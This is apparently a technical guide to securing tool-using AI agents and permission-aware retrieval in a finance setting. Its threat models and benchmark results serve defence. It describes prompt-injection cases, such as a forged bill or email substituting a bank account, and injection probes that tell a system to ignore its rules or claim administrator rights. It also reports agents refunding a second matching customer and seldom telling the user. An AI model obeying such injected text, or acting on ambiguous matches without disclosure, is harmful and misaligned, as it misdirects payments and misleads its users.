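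The clerk's assurance that there is only one Lindner should not override the search. Zhao and colleagues added such a claim to requests where the search had counted two records. The claim raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78% among the 18 earlier agents that reliably acted on single records.

### Tracing a payment back to a bill

A provenance check compares an argument's origin with the origin the task requires. Suppose Harbour Repairs, a new supplier, sends a bill for 640 euros. The clerk saves it as `harbour-repairs.pdf` and asks the agent to pay it. While looking for the order number, the agent reads an email with a different account number and a claim that the supplier has changed banks.

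1. Before the agent reads any outside text, the software turns the clerk's request into a permission for one payment. The account and the amount must come from `harbour-repairs.pdf`.
2. When the agent reads the bill, the software stores the account and amount along with the name of the file. It stores the account from the email separately.
3. The model proposes a payment to an account.
4. The software compares this account with the one from the bill. It refuses the account from the email, even if the model gives a convincing reason for using it.
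5. If the values match, the software marks the permission as used and makes the payment. A repeated call finds no permission left.

The second step needs care because an attacker may have written part of the bill. If the software accepts any number in the file, an account number in small grey type at the bottom will pass. The permission should therefore refer to a particular field, and a separate program should extract it. A completely forged bill would still pass, since the check establishes only that the account number came from the bill, so the company also needs its usual procedure for approving new suppliers.

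### Three ways to track values

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others published in 2025, builds this tracking into how the agent runs. According to Li and colleagues, one model plans the task from the user's request, while a second, isolated model processes untrusted data. A special interpreter carries out the plan and tags each value with its source and who may read it. The bill can supply an account number, but its text cannot add another payment to the plan.

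ToolFence keeps the ordinary agent loop and checks each call before it runs. A separate model sees only the user's request and the company's own tool definitions, and writes a list of permissions. Each permission has a rule for every argument:

| Rule | Accepted value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | The exact value in the request or a trusted record | An amount the clerk typed |
| Derived | A value from a named field in a named tool's result | The account on the bill |
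| Free | Any value, for arguments that carry no authority | The wording of a payment note |

An ordinary program then allows a call only if

$$\text{StageOK} \wedge \text{ToolEffectOK} \wedge \text{BindOK} \wedge (\kappa > 0)$$

These conditions mean that the task has reached the right step, the tool and its effect match the permission, every argument follows its rule, and at least one of the permitted uses $\kappa$ remains. The program checks them and reserves the use in a single operation.

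Li and colleagues compared the two designs on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, measuring the time on a sample of 200 runs:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 6.3 seconds |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% | 81.7 seconds |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% | 10.3 seconds |

Both designs stopped every attack, but CaMeL completed 23.2 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, a much larger drop than ToolFence's. ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the unprotected agent. CaMeL took 12.95 times as long because it repeatedly calls a model to write code for the task.

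The argument rules provide much of ToolFence's protection. On Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B, removing them raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0% and barely increased the number of tasks the agent completed.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a design from a different team, combines two checks just before a tool runs. The path check records how data moves through a task and looks for a route from untrusted or secret material to an unsafe action. The effect check works out what the call would do, to which target, and whether the result would last. It then compares this with what the user's request authorizes.

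The path check alone would make the agent nearly useless for accounts work, because most payments depend on an outside document. In a test on selected AgentDojo cases with Qwen-3.8-27B, either check alone cut attack success from 37.4% to zero, but task completion fell from 76.8% to 13.6% with the path check alone and to 64.6% with the effect check alone. The complete system therefore lets the effect check restore calls that the path check blocked, and it completed 67.2% of tasks.

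That flexibility weakens PACE's mathematical guarantee, because restoring a blocked call can reopen the route that the path check had closed. The guarantee covers a stricter version that PACE's designers did not test. Still, in a small trial with attacks that adapted to the defence, none of 30 succeeded, compared with 21 against the unprotected agent. Across eight full benchmarks, task completion fell by at most three percentage points. On the selected cases from AgentDyn, it fell from 66.7% to 33.3%, so a company should measure the drop on its own tasks.

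CaMeL did worse in PACE's tests than in ToolFence's. Its attack success rate on AgentDojo reached 36.09% with one model, although PACE used newer models and reported the most successful group of attacks instead of an average. Both papers tested CaMeL to show the value of their own systems, so neither settles how well it works when its own designers set it up.

### A trusted value the user never meant

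Provenance checks do little against the Lindner mix-up, because Lindner Paint's account comes from the company's own customer file. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) describe a similar error in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. A user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the model takes the legal team's address from the company directory. A check on origin alone accepts the address because the directory is a trusted source.

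Their system, IntentFlow, also compares the value with what the user authorised. A model turns the request into an intent contract, a list of the permitted action, recipients, files and other targets. A directory that people maintain by hand translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. For an argument $a$ with value $v$ that determines whom or what the call reaches, IntentFlow requires

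$$\text{IntentAuthorizes}(v, a, I) \wedge \text{ProvenanceAllowed}(v, \text{role}(a), P)$$

where $I$ is the intent contract and $P$ is the policy on acceptable sources. The legal team's address fails the first condition.

In 50 tests with a wrong value from a trusted source, a provenance check alone allowed all 50 calls and IntentFlow allowed none. A simplified version of CaMeL's check also blocked all 50, but it required values to appear word for word in the request, so it rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks in which the user had written something like "my manager".

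On the main benchmark of 200 attacks, 50.5% succeeded against provenance alone and 12.0% against IntentFlow. All the attacks that succeeded against IntentFlow changed the content of a message, event or file, but not the target.

IntentFlow can refuse too many legitimate requests when it cannot work out the target. In a separate test with network addresses, it completed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests (46.7%). When it could ask the user about unclear cases, it completed 28 (93.3%), but the test assumed the user always answered correctly.

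These results also depend on information that a company would have to produce itself. For the mostly synthetic benchmark, Ameur and colleagues supplied the correct intent contracts, marked which documents contained attacks, and declared which arguments needed the strict check. When their software had to infer which arguments needed that check in other companies' tools, it missed 25.9% of them. In a trial with a live model, IntentFlow blocked all 17 corrupted calls that the model proposed, but it again received the correct contracts and labels.

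An intent contract that contains only the name "Lindner" does not identify the customer, so the clerk still has to choose. If someone has entered "Lindner" in the directory as short for Lindner Paint, the system will make the same error every time.

A deceived user can also name the wrong target. In one ToolFence test, all five attacks that passed the complete check came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Checks on origin and intent both accept such a value because the user supplied it. Before the first payment to a new account, someone should therefore call the supplier on a number from an earlier contract or another independent source, not the one printed on the bill.

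### Instructions a task depends on

Some legitimate tasks require an agent to follow instructions from outside, so a rule that outside text may never influence its next step would block those tasks along with many attacks. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code with instructions to enter it on a confirmation page. An accounts assistant faces the same situation when a supplier uses its bill to ask customers to quote a reference number or send proof of payment through a web form.

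AgentDyn includes tasks of this type. In the PACE tests, CaMeL completed none of them with two of the three models and 3.75% with the third, while unprotected agents completed between 63.39% and 74.82%. CaMeL's strict separation blocked most of the attacks, but it also kept the agents from completing most of the tasks.

ToolFence handles such cases by allowing new permissions during a task. When the agent needs a step that the original list left out, a separate model decides whether the user's request justifies it. The model should refuse if the agent has invented a sensitive value, such as a recipient. If it approves the step, the ordinary program still checks the call. Without these additions, task completion under attack on Agent Security Bench fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, while attack success hardly changed.

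An attacker can try to get such a permission by making a harmful step look necessary. The AgentLAB benchmark spreads hints across search results, emails, calendar entries and stored files until the attacker's goal seems to be part of the job. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the success rate of these attacks from 76.3% to 29.4%, which is still too high for an agent that can make payments. Li and colleagues note that the reviewing model may approve permissions that are too broad.

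A company can avoid some of this risk by deciding in advance what outside text is allowed to change. For example, a bill may supply the payment reference but not add a second payment. A notice of new bank details goes to a supervisor, who checks it with the supplier, because a model cannot establish from the notice alone whether it is genuine. Refusing all such notices would delay legitimate payments, since suppliers sometimes change banks.

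### Asking a person to confirm

Many systems ask the user to approve risky calls, so that a person decides the cases that software cannot. NIST's warning about people who click "allow" without reading applies here too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests.

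Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

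Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with that check, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. Finance clerks may be more careful with their company's money, but the results still cast doubt on IntentFlow's assumption of a perfect user. In tests where trusted sources supplied wrong values, the version of IntentFlow that asks for confirmation referred 40 of the 50 bad calls to the user. If users rejected only 13.6% of those 40, about 35 would go through.

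Repeated approval is also a poor reason for an agent to stop asking for permission. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, suggests that users may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` does not show what the script will do.

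Most approval requests in real products have this weakness. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that they usually show the raw command on a single line, while previews of the changes are much rarer. A request to pay the repair bill should instead show the facts a clerk needs:

```
WARNING: first payment to this account

Pay:           640.00 euros
To:            Harbour Repairs
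Account:       ends in 4417
Account from:  harbour-repairs.pdf, payment details
Can be undone: until 16:00 today

Agent's note:  Payment for door repair

[ Reject ]     [ Approve this payment ]
```

The software fills in everything except the agent's note. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends putting the software's warning before the agent's words, because the model may give a harmless-sounding reason for a dangerous call. Hidden characters can disguise what a command does, so the paper also recommends showing them as codes. On a locked phone, the user should be able to reject a flagged request but not approve it.

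The approval must apply only to the payment on the screen. In the design Vuppala describes in Biometric Update, the approval record lists the agent, the user's account, the target, one permitted action and what the user saw. The approval works once and expires if unused, and any change to the target requires a new one. The agent must not be able to press the approval button itself. For riskier actions, Vuppala recommends a step the agent cannot perform, such as a passkey or biometric check.

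IntentFlow uses a hash, a short code calculated from data, to detect changes to a call after it has passed its checks. It calculates the hash from the tool and its arguments, then does so again just before the tool runs. If the account has changed in between, the hashes differ and the call stops. A company can apply the same method to the payment that the clerk approved. If the clerk stops the task, the software should also withdraw all open requests so that a late click cannot release a payment.

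Companies should save approval requests for decisions that need a person, such as a first payment to a new account, and skip them for a refund on a named invoice that passes all checks. When a name fits two customers, the agent should ask the clerk which one they mean instead of asking for a yes or no, because the clerk has to read the names to answer. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more mistakes, but people also seem to read them more carefully.

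For actions that the clerk can undo, a notice afterwards may be enough, but the software should send it rather than leaving it to the model. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a way to reverse their actions. Agents that had held back became more willing to act, and 12 acted even though the search had counted a second match. Of these, 11 told the user about it in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The notice should include the customer's full name and a button to cancel the refund.

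## Building retrieval that checks each user's permissions

The clerk can cancel a refund sent to the wrong customer, but nobody can undo the clerk's having read a colleague's salary. The system therefore has to check read permissions before any text reaches the model. This is straightforward for a single record, because `get_invoice` receives an invoice number and can check whether the clerk is allowed to see that invoice. Document search is harder, because the clerk asks a question without naming a document and the search chooses from everything the company has stored.

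### Relevance and the right to read

Suppose the clerk asks why Lindner Print gets a 12% discount. The assistant answers using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store and adds the best passages to the model's context. An ingestion program has already split the documents into short passages, and an encoder model has converted each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. The search converts the question into an embedding too, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.

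The closest passage might come from a memo in which the directors discuss buying Lindner Print. The memo explains the discount better than any invoice, so it ranks first, even though the clerk has no right to read it. The ranking depends only on the question and the text, so a director would get the same one. Keyword search has the same problem.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap. For a question $q$ from user $u$, a secure search over the store $D$ may return only the passages in this set:

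$$\{\, d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \ \wedge\ P(u, d) = \text{permit} \,\}$$

The system retrieves a passage $d$ only if its relevance score is above the threshold $\theta$ and the access policy $P$ permits the user to read it. Ordinary search software checks only the relevance score.

Instructing the model not to reveal the memo comes too late. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that injection detectors and better-trained models act after the text has reached the model, and that neither alone prevents the extraction of private knowledge. Arceo and Narsing go further and assume that the model may leak anything in its context.

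### From the document store to the context

Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a system for a customer that wanted briefings from highly sensitive files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. When the system ingests a document, it also reads the access-control list, which records who may read or change the document. A SharePoint document can inherit its permissions from a folder, and the folder from a site, but the search index has no such hierarchy. The system therefore works out the final list for each document and stores it.

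A program that copies everything needs wide access. In Microsoft's system, the program could read only the sites that an administrator had granted one by one, because with permission to read every site, a break-in would have exposed the whole company. The permission lists identify people by permanent ID numbers instead of email addresses. If Anna Weber leaves and a new employee with the same name later gets her address, a list of addresses would give the new employee access to the files the first Anna Weber could read.

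The program then attaches the list to every passage, since the search returns passages, not whole documents. A passage without a list should stay hidden until someone repairs it. The post's sample code needs correcting at this step because it joins a document's group IDs into one long string, while the post's filter looks for each ID as a separate entry.

Most documents' access lists name a group such as "Accounts" rather than the clerk, who may belong to that group only through a smaller group inside it. The software therefore has to look up all of the clerk's groups, including indirect ones, before it searches. Microsoft counts failure to do this among the causes of overexposure, but when a list grants access and never denies it, a missing group is more likely to hide documents that the clerk is allowed to read.

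The search adapter could look like this:

```python
def search_documents(query, *, session):
    readers = {session.user} | directory.groups_of(session.user)
    hits = index.search(query, limit=10,
                        tenant=session.tenant, readable_by=readers)
    allowed = [h for h in hits
               if source.may_read(session.user, h.document_id)]
    return [{"title": h.title, "text": h.text} for h in allowed[:5]]
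```

The model supplies only `query`. The index compares `readers` with the list on each passage and returns up to ten permitted passages. Because the copied lists may be out of date, the adapter then checks the user's access to each one in the original document store. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, also describes a second permission check just before retrieved content enters the model. The adapter passes on at most five passages, so the recheck can remove a few without reducing the number the model receives. If the directory or the document store doesn't respond, the function should return an error and no text.

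*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a document retrieval design whose permission gate checks the user's role and relationship to the document. The gate doesn't use the request itself, so neither persuasive wording nor an injected instruction can produce an exception.

*ARBITER* (2025) took the opposite approach, using a language model to help decide what each role may see. On synthetic data, it reached 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89, where F1 accounts for both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, notes that a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 in the same comparison. A model may still be useful for suggesting labels when a company has never recorded who may read what, but a 15% error rate is too high for it to be the only control on access to payroll data.

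### Four ways to apply the permissions

The sketch combines pre-filtering, which applies permissions inside the search, with a live check at the source. A company could instead use post-filtering, which removes forbidden results after the search, or build a separate index for each group of readers.

| Method | Safety | Freshness | Speed | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | High, since a search cannot reach the other indexes | A change of rights means moving or copying passages | Fast search, but shared passages take up space several times | Full |
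| Pre-filtering | High, if the copied lists are right | As current as the copied lists | Fast in most engines | Full or nearly full |
| Post-filtering | Lower, since forbidden text leaves the index | As current as the copied lists | Fast until the search has to fetch many more passages | Poor for users who may read little |
| Live check at the source | The same as post-filtering, if used alone | Current | One extra request per document | The same as post-filtering, if used alone |

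Post-filtering, which fetches results first and checks permissions afterward, is the easiest approach to build. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it insufficient alone, because the index has already returned the forbidden passage and only a single filter keeps it from the model. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which post-filtering exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of basic queries. That figure probably includes text that only the application received, since a working filter would have removed it before the model saw it. But application code often writes search results to logs and caches, where other people may find them.

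Separate indexes are safest and suit groups that share nothing, such as the client companies of an accounting service. Inside one company, people's access rights overlap, so separate indexes hold copies of the same documents. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) gives an example with three roles, in which one index per role stores 1.5 times as many embeddings as a shared index. Hundreds of overlapping groups would create many more copies, and people with several roles would need either a search across several indexes or an index for their own combination of roles.

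EffVEDA, a design by Han and colleagues, puts passages with exactly the same readers into one block, then copies or merges blocks until it reaches a storage limit that the company sets. In tests with one role per query, it searched 8.46 to 32.59 times as fast as HoneyBee, an earlier way to divide an index by role. Han and colleagues concede that a single index with post-filtering is more efficient for users who are allowed to read most of the collection, such as a managing director, because the filter would remove few of their results.

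Pre-filtering can miss passages the user is allowed to read. Large collections usually rely on an approximate index, in which each passage is linked to its nearest neighbours and the search follows these links. If the engine simply ignored forbidden passages, it could cut the path to permitted ones. Some engines add extra links to prevent this. Developers should check a sample of filtered searches against an exhaustive search of every passage the user is allowed to read, even if the product's description promises filtered search.

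*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines three of the methods in an example about an officer who may see only the claims in her queue. The search applies a pre-filter, a post-filter then catches mistakes, and the most sensitive class of documents has a separate space. For an accounts department, that class would include payroll.

### How post-filtering loses readable passages

Suppose the index holds 10,000 passages and the clerk may read 2% of them, or 200. The model needs five passages. To allow for losses, the search fetches the 25 best matches and then removes those that the clerk may not read. The expected number left is

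$$25 \times 0.02 = 0.5$$

In about 60% of searches nothing would remain, and the assistant would report that it had found no information, although the answer might be in one of the 200 readable passages. To expect five readable passages, the search has to fetch

$$\frac{5}{0.02} = 250$$

Even then, it would end up with fewer than five about 44% of the time, because 5 is only an average.

These figures assume that a passage's rank is unrelated to whether the clerk is allowed to read it, which is seldom true for real questions. If the clerk asks about invoices, most of the best matches are invoices, which the clerk is allowed to read, so the filter removes few of them. If the clerk asks about a reorganisation, the best matches are management papers, and even the first 250 may include nothing the clerk is allowed to read.

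Fetching more also makes the search slower. Han and colleagues measure this with an inflation factor, the number of passages in the index divided by the number that the user may read, rounded up:

$$\lambda = \left\lceil \frac{10{,}000}{200} \right\rceil = 50$$

An approximate search usually keeps 5 to 10 times as many candidates as it returns, or 25 to 50 for five results. To make up for the forbidden passages, it has to multiply that by $\lambda$ and keep 1,250 to 2,500. Comparing the question directly with each of the 200 passages the clerk can read would take less work and miss none of them. EffVEDA uses direct comparison for small blocks for the same reason.

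Filtering out forbidden passages after ranking does no harm when few of them compete for the top places. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested permission checks on agents' stored memories. Each test history contained only eight distracting items, and the post-filter could check 20, so it found exactly as many permitted items as a filter applied before ranking. Without any filter, forbidden items got into 82% of 100,000 contexts. They also pushed out permitted ones, and applying permissions before ranking raised the share of relevant permitted items among the top five by about 30 percentage points.

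A small pilot can therefore make post-filtering look fine. The losses appear later, when the company adds the rest of its documents.

### The experiment by Arceo and Narsing

Arceo and Narsing, who work for the software company Red Hat, tested OGX, an open-source framework for running agents. They created three synthetic tenants for finance, engineering and legal. Each had 100 documents of about 512 tokens (word fragments), and the subjects partly overlapped. They varied whether the search checked permissions and whether the agent loop ran on the server or on the client (the user's side of the connection).

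Each of the four configurations received 300 permitted queries and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user's search for engineering documents. Another 90 probes used prompt injection, such as ordering the system to ignore its rules, claiming to be an administrator or asking for a debugging mode. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned at least one forbidden passage.

| Agent loop | Permission filter | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
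|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 98–100% | 80.0% |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 62.2% |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary probes leaked more often than the injections. Arceo and Narsing attribute both kinds of leak to normal ranking, so an attacker can sometimes get a document just by asking a plain question. The filter stopped both because it compares the user's attributes with the document's and ignores the wording of the query.

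The permission check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Confirming the user's identity took about 14 of them, finding the tenant's store about 5, and evaluating the policy less than 1. A model reached over the internet took 3 to 7 seconds to answer, so users would be unlikely to notice the delay. But the test used a simple stand-in for the identity service, and a company's real one may be slower.

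Completeness was a bigger problem. The main tests used sqlite-vec, a small search engine that cannot apply permissions during the search, so OGX had to post-filter and fetched five times as many passages as it needed. Recall, the share of relevant permitted passages that appeared among the top five results, was 1.000 with 100 passages in the index. It fell to 0.100 with 1,000, to 0.010 with 10,000 and to 0.002 with 50,000. Nothing leaked at any size, and filtering never took more than 3 milliseconds, so a company that monitored only leaks and response times would have missed the drop in recall.

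Arceo and Narsing recommend engines that apply the filter during the search, such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus. They report that recall stays at 1.000 with these engines, but their detailed measurements by size cover only sqlite-vec.

A correct filter must produce zero leakage, so the result is less surprising than it looks. It depends on the login service assigning each user to the right tenant, every document carrying the right owner from the start and keeping it, and the search engine applying the filters it receives. The experiment didn't test what happens when one of these conditions fails. Its permissions were also simpler than a real office's, because each document belonged to exactly one tenant. A company where 40 groups share folders in different combinations has many more chances to get a permission list wrong.

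The paper excludes attackers who have taken over the server, employees with access to the infrastructure, and attacks that infer data from response times. It also excludes anything the model learned in training. If a company trained its model on payroll records, no search filter can stop the model from repeating them.

### Why the server must apply the filter

The filter worked equally well when the agent loop ran on the client, but a client-side loop is safe only as long as it calls the filtered search. Someone who modifies the program on a laptop, or a developer who mistypes an address, can reach the unfiltered search instead, and leakage then returns to the level in the first row of the table. When the loop runs on the server, the client can still choose what to ask but can't change how the search runs.

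Moving the whole loop to the server made answers about 3 seconds slower in the tests, partly because the system waited for the complete reply before sending anything. With 25 requests at a time and the filter on, the server handled 2.6 queries per second, compared with 4.2 for the client setup. Arceo and Narsing expect most companies to mix the two, with permissions, stored conversations and logs on the server and less sensitive work on the client. For the accounts assistant, the search adapter has to be on the server, and the index must refuse requests from anywhere else.

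Some searches also follow links, for example from an invoice to a contract and from there to a legal opinion. The adapter has to check permission at every step, because a user who can read the invoice is not necessarily allowed to read the opinion.

### Row-level security

Many of the clerk's questions have no answer in any document. The total owed by one customer is a number that a database has to calculate. Databases can apply permissions themselves through row-level security, the rules on individual rows that Supabase also offers. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a company could limit sales staff to their own customers' invoices like this:

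```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_customers ON invoices
FOR SELECT
USING (account_manager = current_user);
```

The database then adds the condition to every query on the table. If a saleswoman's agent requests all invoices, it receives only her customers' invoices, even if the developer forgot to filter and the model wrote the query.

The rule needs the right value in `current_user`, which a shared service account cannot supply. Many applications keep the shared account, pass the person's name in a session setting, and have the rule read it from there. This approach is acceptable behind narrow adapters but not behind `run_sql`, because the model could write a command that changes the setting. Administrators and the table's owner normally bypass the rules, so the agent should not log in as either. The key in the Supabase demonstration also bypassed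 the rules.

Passages and their embeddings can be stored as rows in the same database and protected by the same kind of rule. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared this arrangement with a separate vector database that relied on a filter in the application. Because of a bug, the application's filter leaked another tenant's data in two of 1,000 queries, while the database's own rules leaked nothing. Two leaks are too few to estimate a rate, and a different application might have had no bug or a worse one. The single database also needed only about 120 lines of code to keep documents and permissions in sync, compared with about 1,800 for the separate setup, which leaves fewer places for such a bug.

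Searches without conditions were equally fast in both systems. According to the paper, specialised vector databases should keep an advantage for simple similarity searches over 100 million embeddings, far more than most accounts departments have. But row-level security doesn't guarantee complete results. A database may apply the rule after an approximate index has picked the candidates, which can leave out results the user is allowed to see, as with any other post-filter.

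### When the model queries tables

A document filter checks text that already exists. When a model writes a database query, the answer doesn't exist until the query runs, and it may combine data the user is allowed to read with data they aren't. *Beyond Document Retrieval* divides the permission check into three questions: whether the user may see this customer, whether the user's role covers this area of the business, and which columns the software has to hide. Row-level security can handle the first, and the database's ordinary table and column permissions can usually handle the other two.

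Correct permissions can still produce a misleading answer. Suppose the saleswoman asks how much money customers owe the company. The rule removes everyone else's customers, the database adds up the rest, and the model reports 48,000 euros as the company's total. That total is wrong, even though no data leaked and no error appeared. Missing rows change a sum, whereas a passage missing from a document search makes the answer less detailed.

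The paper recommends that the agent refuse such a request, ask the user to narrow it, or return the permitted part with an explanation. A message that the agent could not retrieve the legal department's claims reveals that there are some, so it is safer for the explanation to describe what the answer covers, as in "This total covers the customers assigned to you." The software can generate that sentence from the rule it applied, so the model doesn't have to supply it.

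In a small trial, two agents received the same 21 questions for four roles, using two synthetic data sources. The first agent translated each question into a query and ran it. The second first checked permissions, identified the customer, and tested whether the tables could answer the question, and it stopped if something was missing. The first agent broke the access rules seven times and gave eight confidently wrong answers. The second did neither, and it handled 95% of the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the first. Both were 90% accurate on the questions that both chose to answer.

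Both agents were given the correct interpretation of each question, so the trial did not test interpretation, the step where a language model is most likely to go wrong. The results support the checks themselves, but 21 synthetic questions cannot show how often real staff would get a wrong total.

A query that uses only permitted columns can still reveal confidential data. If the saleswoman may see average salaries by department, she can learn the salary of anyone who is the only employee in a department. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tests whether models write queries that use only the tables, columns and operations a role permits. It leaves such indirect leaks to future work, so a good score is little evidence that a system prevents them. An adapter can block the simplest leaks by returning averages only for groups of, say, ten or more people. Someone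 can still compare two overlapping groups to work out one person's salary, so a company should offer salary statistics as a few fixed reports instead of open queries.

### Permissions built into the embeddings

Some researchers have tried to avoid a separate permission filter by changing the embeddings. They assign each access policy a secret transformation, such as a rotation of the embedding vectors. A trusted server applies it to the embeddings of the policy's documents and of questions from users allowed to read them. A question's embedding is then close to those of documents under the same policy and far from all others, so an ordinary similarity search returns only permitted passages.

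Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, analysed this approach. One variant also attaches an anchor to each embedding, a block of extra numbers $a_p$ that marks policy $p$, scaled by a factor $M$. All embeddings have length 1, and anchors of different policies are at right angles to each other. Before a common scaling, the similarity between a question $e_q$ and a document $e$ is

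$$\langle e_q, e \rangle + M^2 \quad \text{under the same policy}, \qquad \langle R_p e_q, R_{p'} e \rangle \quad \text{under different policies}$$

where $R_p$ and $R_{p'}$ are the two policies' rotations. Each product in angle brackets lies between −1 and 1. The worst match under the same policy therefore scores at least $M^2 - 1$, and the best match under another policy at most 1. If $M^2 > 2$, every permitted document ranks above every forbidden one.

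The separation also worked in a test on medical documents with nine access policies. Without protection, every query returned at least one forbidden document among its ten results. No query did so with any of three published methods, or with a combination of two of them. Protected search also found as many relevant permitted documents as a search run after the forbidden documents had been removed.

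But the transformation hid little else. An attacker who had 200 to 400 pairs of original and transformed embeddings could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the top ten results. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, depending on the method and the encoder, the attacker could forge questions that the search accepted under someone else's policy. The company that hosts the database could sort the stored embeddings by policy almost perfectly without any pairs, because each policy's documents form a visible cluster.

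The first two attacks assume a user who conspires with the hosting company to obtain the pairs, which most businesses will consider unlikely. Nouyep and colleagues tested research software and know of no commercial product that uses it. They mainly suggest that a trusted server verify each transformed question before it reaches the database. A company that runs such a server can apply an ordinary permission filter there, which is easier to inspect and change. The transformations would then be at most an extra layer of protection for a company that doesn't trust its database host, and encryption designed for searching may work better for that.

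### How Azure AI Search enforces permissions

Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service for companies that build their own applications, can filter documents by permission using either a hand-written filter or a built-in one. With the hand-written filter, according to Microsoft, the application passes a user or group to the search as text, and the search leaves out documents without a matching entry. This works with every version of the service, but the application has to supply the right identity every time.

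In the May 2026 preview of the built-in method, according to Microsoft, the application sends its own credentials and the signed-in user's token with each search, and a document appears only if both identities have access. The service looks up the user's groups in the company directory, builds a permission filter itself and adds it to any filter the application has set. If the lookup fails, the service returns an error instead of a partly filtered list. With extra configuration, the preview can also recognise SharePoint's own site groups, such as a site's members or visitors.

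A user needs only one matching permission to find a document. Anyone who can read a whole storage container can therefore find every document in it, even if a document's own access list doesn't include them. An administrator who wants to restrict a single file has to check the rights to its container first.

The index also doesn't reproduce every rule of the original store. Microsoft's *Use an ADLS Gen2 indexer to ingest permission metadata* explains that, for files in Azure's data lake, the search applies roles, groups and access-control lists but doesn't evaluate conditions based on attributes. If a company lets staff read files in a container only if they have a certain label, the search may not apply that condition. Microsoft also warns that the search might not enforce permission entries beyond the limits of 32 per data lake file and 1,000 per SharePoint file. Granting rights to groups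 instead of individuals keeps the lists short, and the recheck at the source covers rules that the index cannot hold.

For troubleshooting, a developer can add a request header that turns off the permission filter, so the request returns everything. The header works only for accounts with a special right, which the agent's account should never have.

In two preview versions from 2025, the service returned all documents when a search had valid application credentials but no user token, so one forgotten header could expose the whole index. Since November 2025, such a search has returned only documents open to everyone, in every version that supports these permissions. A company can test this quickly by searching without a user token and checking the results for anything confidential.

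## Keeping document permissions correct over time

A permission filter enforces whatever the access lists contain. If the list for the payroll file includes all staff, the search will return payroll data to a clerk, and testing the filter won't reveal the problem. The lists also go out of date as people change jobs, and they don't automatically cover the copies that an assistant makes of what it reads.

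### Files that everyone can open

Suppose the head of finance saved a salary plan in a project folder in 2021 and opened the folder to all staff because that was quicker than naming the twelve project members. The project ended, and nobody changed the folder's permissions. This did little harm for five years because employees had to know where the file was to open it. Then the company adds the folder to the assistant's index, and a clerk who asks how pay rises work gets the salary plan as the best match.

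Security teams call it oversharing when a folder's access list includes people who shouldn't have access. Checking permissions live at the source doesn't help, because the source has the same list. Oversharing also gives a hijacked agent more to leak. The company has to correct the list, preferably before it indexes the folder.

### Missing and damaged labels

Many companies also put sensitivity labels such as "Internal" or "Confidential" on documents and filter by them. These labels can be missing or wrong, and Liu and colleagues tested both faults on 192 documents with four small language models. The ranges show the lowest and highest results among the models, and answer quality is scored from 0 to 1.

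| State of the labels | Forbidden documents let through | Forbidden text copied word for word | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 0% | 0% | 0.250–0.369 |
| Some missing, filter allows unlabelled documents | 12.5% | 9.4–12.5% | 0.252–0.369 |
| Some missing, filter refuses unlabelled documents | 0% | 0% | 0.226–0.349 |
| Some wrong | 12.5% | 0–12.5% | 0.241–0.350 |

Refusing unlabelled documents stopped the leak but made the answers slightly worse. It does not protect against wrong labels, because the filter cannot distinguish them from correct ones.

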